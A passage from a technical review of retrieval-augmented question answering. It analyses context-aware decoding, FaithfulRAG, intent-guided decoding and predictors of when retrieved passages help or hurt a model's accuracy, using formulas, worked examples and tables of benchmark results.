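Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into words. Changing it leaves the weights alone, so it is a cleaner test of how the two sources compete. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the model with and without the passage and amplifies the difference. For a question q, a passage d and a possible next token x, leaving out the earlier tokens of the answer, the formula is:

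new p(x) ∝ p(x | d, q) × [p(x | d, q) / p(x | q)]^α

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If α is 0, this is ordinary RAG. A larger α favors whatever the passage made more probable.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.8 without the passage. A misleading passage lowers this to 0.6, so ordinary RAG still gives the right answer. With α = 1, the right answer scores 0.6 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.45 and the wrong one scores 0.4 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.8. After rescaling, the right answer has a probability of 0.36, so the model gets the question wrong, as it would with any α above about 0.41.

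The same formula can rescue a question that the model doesn't know. The table compares the two cases.

| Probability of the right answer | No passage | With the passage | Context-aware decoding (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known question, misleading passage | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Unknown question, helpful passage | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

Context-aware decoding amplifies the passage's effect on the answer, whether the passage helps or hurts. It would worsen over-reliance because it does the most damage when the passage has already shifted the model away from a correct answer.

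If a model gives its prior odds a weight of w, as in Kawada and Kellis's formula, context-aware decoding changes that weight to (1 + α)w − α. A weight of 1 stays at 1, although the passage's own influence still grows. When α is 1, a weight of 0.4 becomes −0.2, so for a passage of a given strength, the model would be less likely to give an answer the higher its prior odds were. At α = 1 this happens for any weight below 0.5, including some that Kawada and Kellis measured.

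In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested context-aware decoding on Llama 3.1-8B with unaltered passages that supported the right answer. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.9% on MuSiQue and from 95.2% to 91.1% on SQuAD. A related method that first checks for a conflict between the passage and the model's memory lost less than 1 point on each dataset. The results don't separate questions the model could already answer from those it couldn't, but they show that stronger reliance on a good passage can reduce accuracy.

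The study's error analysis suggests that this is because pushing a model toward a passage doesn't ensure that it finds the right part. On MuSiQue passages that contradicted the models' knowledge, a decoding method that favored the text reduced the share of answers that relied on the model's memory from 13.6% to 7.3%. But the share in which the model took the wrong answer from the text rose from 5.2% to 14.3%. The change on SQuAD was similar.

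### Using memory to read the passage

FaithfulRAG, a method from Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, lets the model examine its own knowledge before it answers. The model lists what someone would need to know to answer the question, writes a short text from memory, and breaks that text into separate facts. A program then picks out the parts of the supplied passage that most resemble those facts. The model drafts an answer from these parts, judges whether they are reliable and sufficient, adds material from the full passage if they aren't, and reasons step by step to a final answer.

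With Llama 3.1-8B, this raised accuracy from 67.8% to 79.9% on the conflicting MuSiQue passages and from 69.5% to 86.3% on the SQuAD ones. The tests appear to count the passage's answer as correct, even when a program has made it false, so they measure how well the model reads a contradicting passage and not whether it can reject one. A system that scored well could still replace a correct answer it already knew with a false one from the passage.

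FaithfulRAG's results on unaltered passages are more relevant here. It raised accuracy by 1.3 points on MuSiQue and 1.4 on SQuAD, while every other method compared lowered accuracy on at least one of the two. The gains are small, but they suggest that some errors with good passages come from poor reading, and that a model can reduce these errors by using what it knows to find the relevant lines.

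### Decoding that can favor either source

*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) introduces Intent-Guided Decoding, a method that can push an answer toward the passage or toward the model's memory. The method compares three sets of predictions: one from the user's ordinary RAG prompt, one from a prompt to follow the passage strictly, and one averaged over three closed-book prompts.

The method first checks whether to use the closed-book answer outright. It does so only if the closed-book prompts largely agree, if they make their answer at least three times as probable as the passage's answer, and if the ordinary RAG prompt doesn't favor the passage's answer. Otherwise it adjusts each token:

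new p(x) ∝ p_user(x) × [p_passage(x) / p_memory(x)]^λ

λ favors the passage when it is positive and memory when it is negative. Context-aware decoding is the special case in which λ is a fixed positive number and the user's prompt is the same as the passage prompt. In this method, λ stays near zero unless the passage and memory predictions clearly differ. Its sign depends on which prediction is more certain and on whether the user asked for the truth or for what the document states. Tok-RAG, the method based on the token-level theory, also chooses between predictions with and without passages, but its choice doesn't depend on what the user wants.

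Jin, Yang and Chen tested five models with an instruction to put the truth first and treat the text with caution. The table shows the average percentage of true answers for three question sets in which the text supported the right answer and three in which it supported a false one.

| Model | Right text, ordinary RAG | Right text, new method | False text, no passage | False text, ordinary RAG | False text, new method |
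|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7 | 82.3 | 70.3 | 17.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3-8B | 83.7 | 79.7 | 66.6 | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.9 | 69.1 | 60.3 | 13.4 | 42.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.3 | 77.3 | 61.1 | 32.5 | 56.9 |

With false text, the method recovered most of the accuracy that the models had without a passage by weakening the passage's influence on word choice. Neither the model nor the passage changed, so this is good evidence that this influence caused the losses.

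When the text supported the right answer, accuracy fell in all 15 comparisons, by 0.6 to 7.2 points. If most errors with good passages came from following them too closely, a shift toward memory should have helped. However, the averages include questions the model could not answer from memory, so the method may have protected some answers the model knew while losing more that only the passage could supply.

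The shift toward memory may not explain the whole decline, because interfering with a model's predictions seems to lower accuracy slightly on its own. When the instruction was to follow the text strictly, the method pushed answers toward the passage rather than memory, and accuracy with supporting text still fell in 12 of 15 comparisons. The average change was −1.0 points, compared with −3.6 when the instruction was to put the truth first.

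The method is worthwhile only if enough passages are false. If the two halves of the table represent true and false passages in a working system, the method breaks even when about 5% of passages are false for Qwen3-32B and about 15% for Llama 3-8B, with the other models in between. Few human-annotated passages assert a false answer, so the method would probably do more harm than good with them. It would suit a collection with many errors or deliberate falsehoods.

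How strongly the method favors the model's memory also has to be set in advance. With Qwen2.5-14B, using one closed-book prompt instead of three raised accuracy from 81.4% to 85.5% when the model was given supporting text, but lowered it from 73.7% to 54.5% when the text was false. Jin, Yang and Chen consider it a central limitation that no single setting suits every question.

### Deciding when to use a passage

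A system can also leave out the passage when the model is likely to do better without it. Yoran and colleagues tried a simple version that needs no access to the model's weights. The model answers once with the passage and once without it, and a small separate model checks whether the passage supports the first answer. If it doesn't, the system uses the second.

In the *Faculty* example, this check should reject "Elizabeth Avellan", since the passage never mentions her, and restore the answer that was counted as right. In the tests, retrieval without the check lowered average accuracy on two of five question sets, but with the check it lowered accuracy on none. The check also rejected many helpful passages, which reduced the gains on the other sets. It can't stop a model from adopting a false answer that the passage clearly states.

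Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained programs to predict how much retrieval would help with each question. They defined the benefit as the logarithm of the ratio of answer quality with passages to answer quality without them, so a positive number means that the passages help. They tested Falcon 3-10B and Llama 3.1-8B with five Wikipedia passages per question.

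Measures based on the question alone, such as how rare its words were, barely predicted the benefit of retrieval, with correlations of about 0 to 0.14. Changes in the model's confidence predicted it better, with correlations mostly between 0.35 and 0.55 for Falcon. For Llama, they ranged from around zero to above 0.5 depending on the measure of answer quality, so confidence isn't a dependable guide for every model.

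The best practical predictor uses the model's internal state just before the model writes an answer. One part estimates how good the closed-book answer would be from the question alone, which indicates whether the model already knows the answer. Another part estimates how good the answer would be with the passages included. The system uses the passages only if the second estimate is higher. The table shows Falcon's average scores with passages retrieved by BM25, as graded out of 100 by a judge model.

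| Policy | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use passages | 38.0 | 31.7 | 62.3 |
| Always use passages | 47.7 | 52.5 | 76.4 |
| Predict from the question and passages | 49.1 | 51.9 | 76.5 |
| Predict by comparing both finished answers | 49.2 | 51.3 | 77.3 |
| Predict from the model's internal state | 50.1 | 53.0 | 78.2 |
| Perfect choice for every question | 55.8 | 58.7 | 82.1 |

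On all three datasets, the internal predictor beat always using passages, but only by 0.5 to 2.4 points. It achieved 30% of the possible improvement on Natural Questions, 8% on HotpotQA and 32% on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, the other two predictors did worse than always using passages.

The result here also depends on how answers are scored. On TriviaQA, comparing both finished answers captured 79% of the possible improvement when scored by the measure the predictor was trained to predict, but only 17% when scored by the judge.

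### The cost of a wrong prediction

If each answer is either right or wrong, the accuracy gap between always using passages and choosing perfectly when to use them is the share of all questions that passages turn from right to wrong. This share is k(1 − r), where k is the share answered correctly without passages and r, the retention rate, is the fraction of those that stay correct with them. For Falcon on Natural Questions the gap is 8.1 points, which implies a retention rate of about 79%. Passages still raised accuracy by 9.7 points overall, so they must also have corrected wrong answers on about 17.8% of questions.

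Suppose a predictor withholds passages from a share a of the questions they would harm, and from a share b of the questions they would help. Accuracy then changes by:

a × k(1 − r) − b × (1 − k)g

Withholding is worthwhile only if a/b is greater than the number of questions gained for each one lost. The next table gives that number for Falcon and for two models that Zhang, Bi and colleagues tested with human-annotated passages.

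| Model and passages | Lost (% of all questions) | Gained (% of all questions) | Smallest useful a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3-10B, BM25, Natural Questions | 8.1 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Falcon 3-10B, BM25, TriviaQA | 5.7 | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| Falcon 3-10B, BM25, HotpotQA | 6.2 | 27.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, human-annotated, TriviaQA | 2.8 | 18.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, human-annotated, Natural Questions | 2.8 | 37.0 | 13 |
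| Qwen3-32B, human-annotated, MS MARCO | 1.2 | 51.0 | 42 |

A predictor that identifies half of the harmful cases and wrongly withholds a tenth of the helpful passages has a ratio of 5. On Natural Questions, it would raise Falcon's accuracy with BM25 by 2.3 points but lower Llama's accuracy with human-annotated passages by the same amount. Dado and colleagues likewise found, with real retrievers, that choosing when to use passages generally helped more with BM25 than with a better dense retriever. With the dense retriever, some predictors did slightly worse than always using the passages.

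This also explains the mixed results when Qwen3-8B discarded passages it judged useless. A filter has to be very accurate to improve a set of passages that is already good.

The limit falls as models learn more. If a model knows 90% of the answers, still gets 95% of those right when given passages, and gets 60% of the rest right with their help, a ratio of 1.3 would be enough. Deciding when to retrieve should therefore be most valuable for strong models and well-known subjects. Experiments on models with 8 to 10 billion weights can't test this directly.
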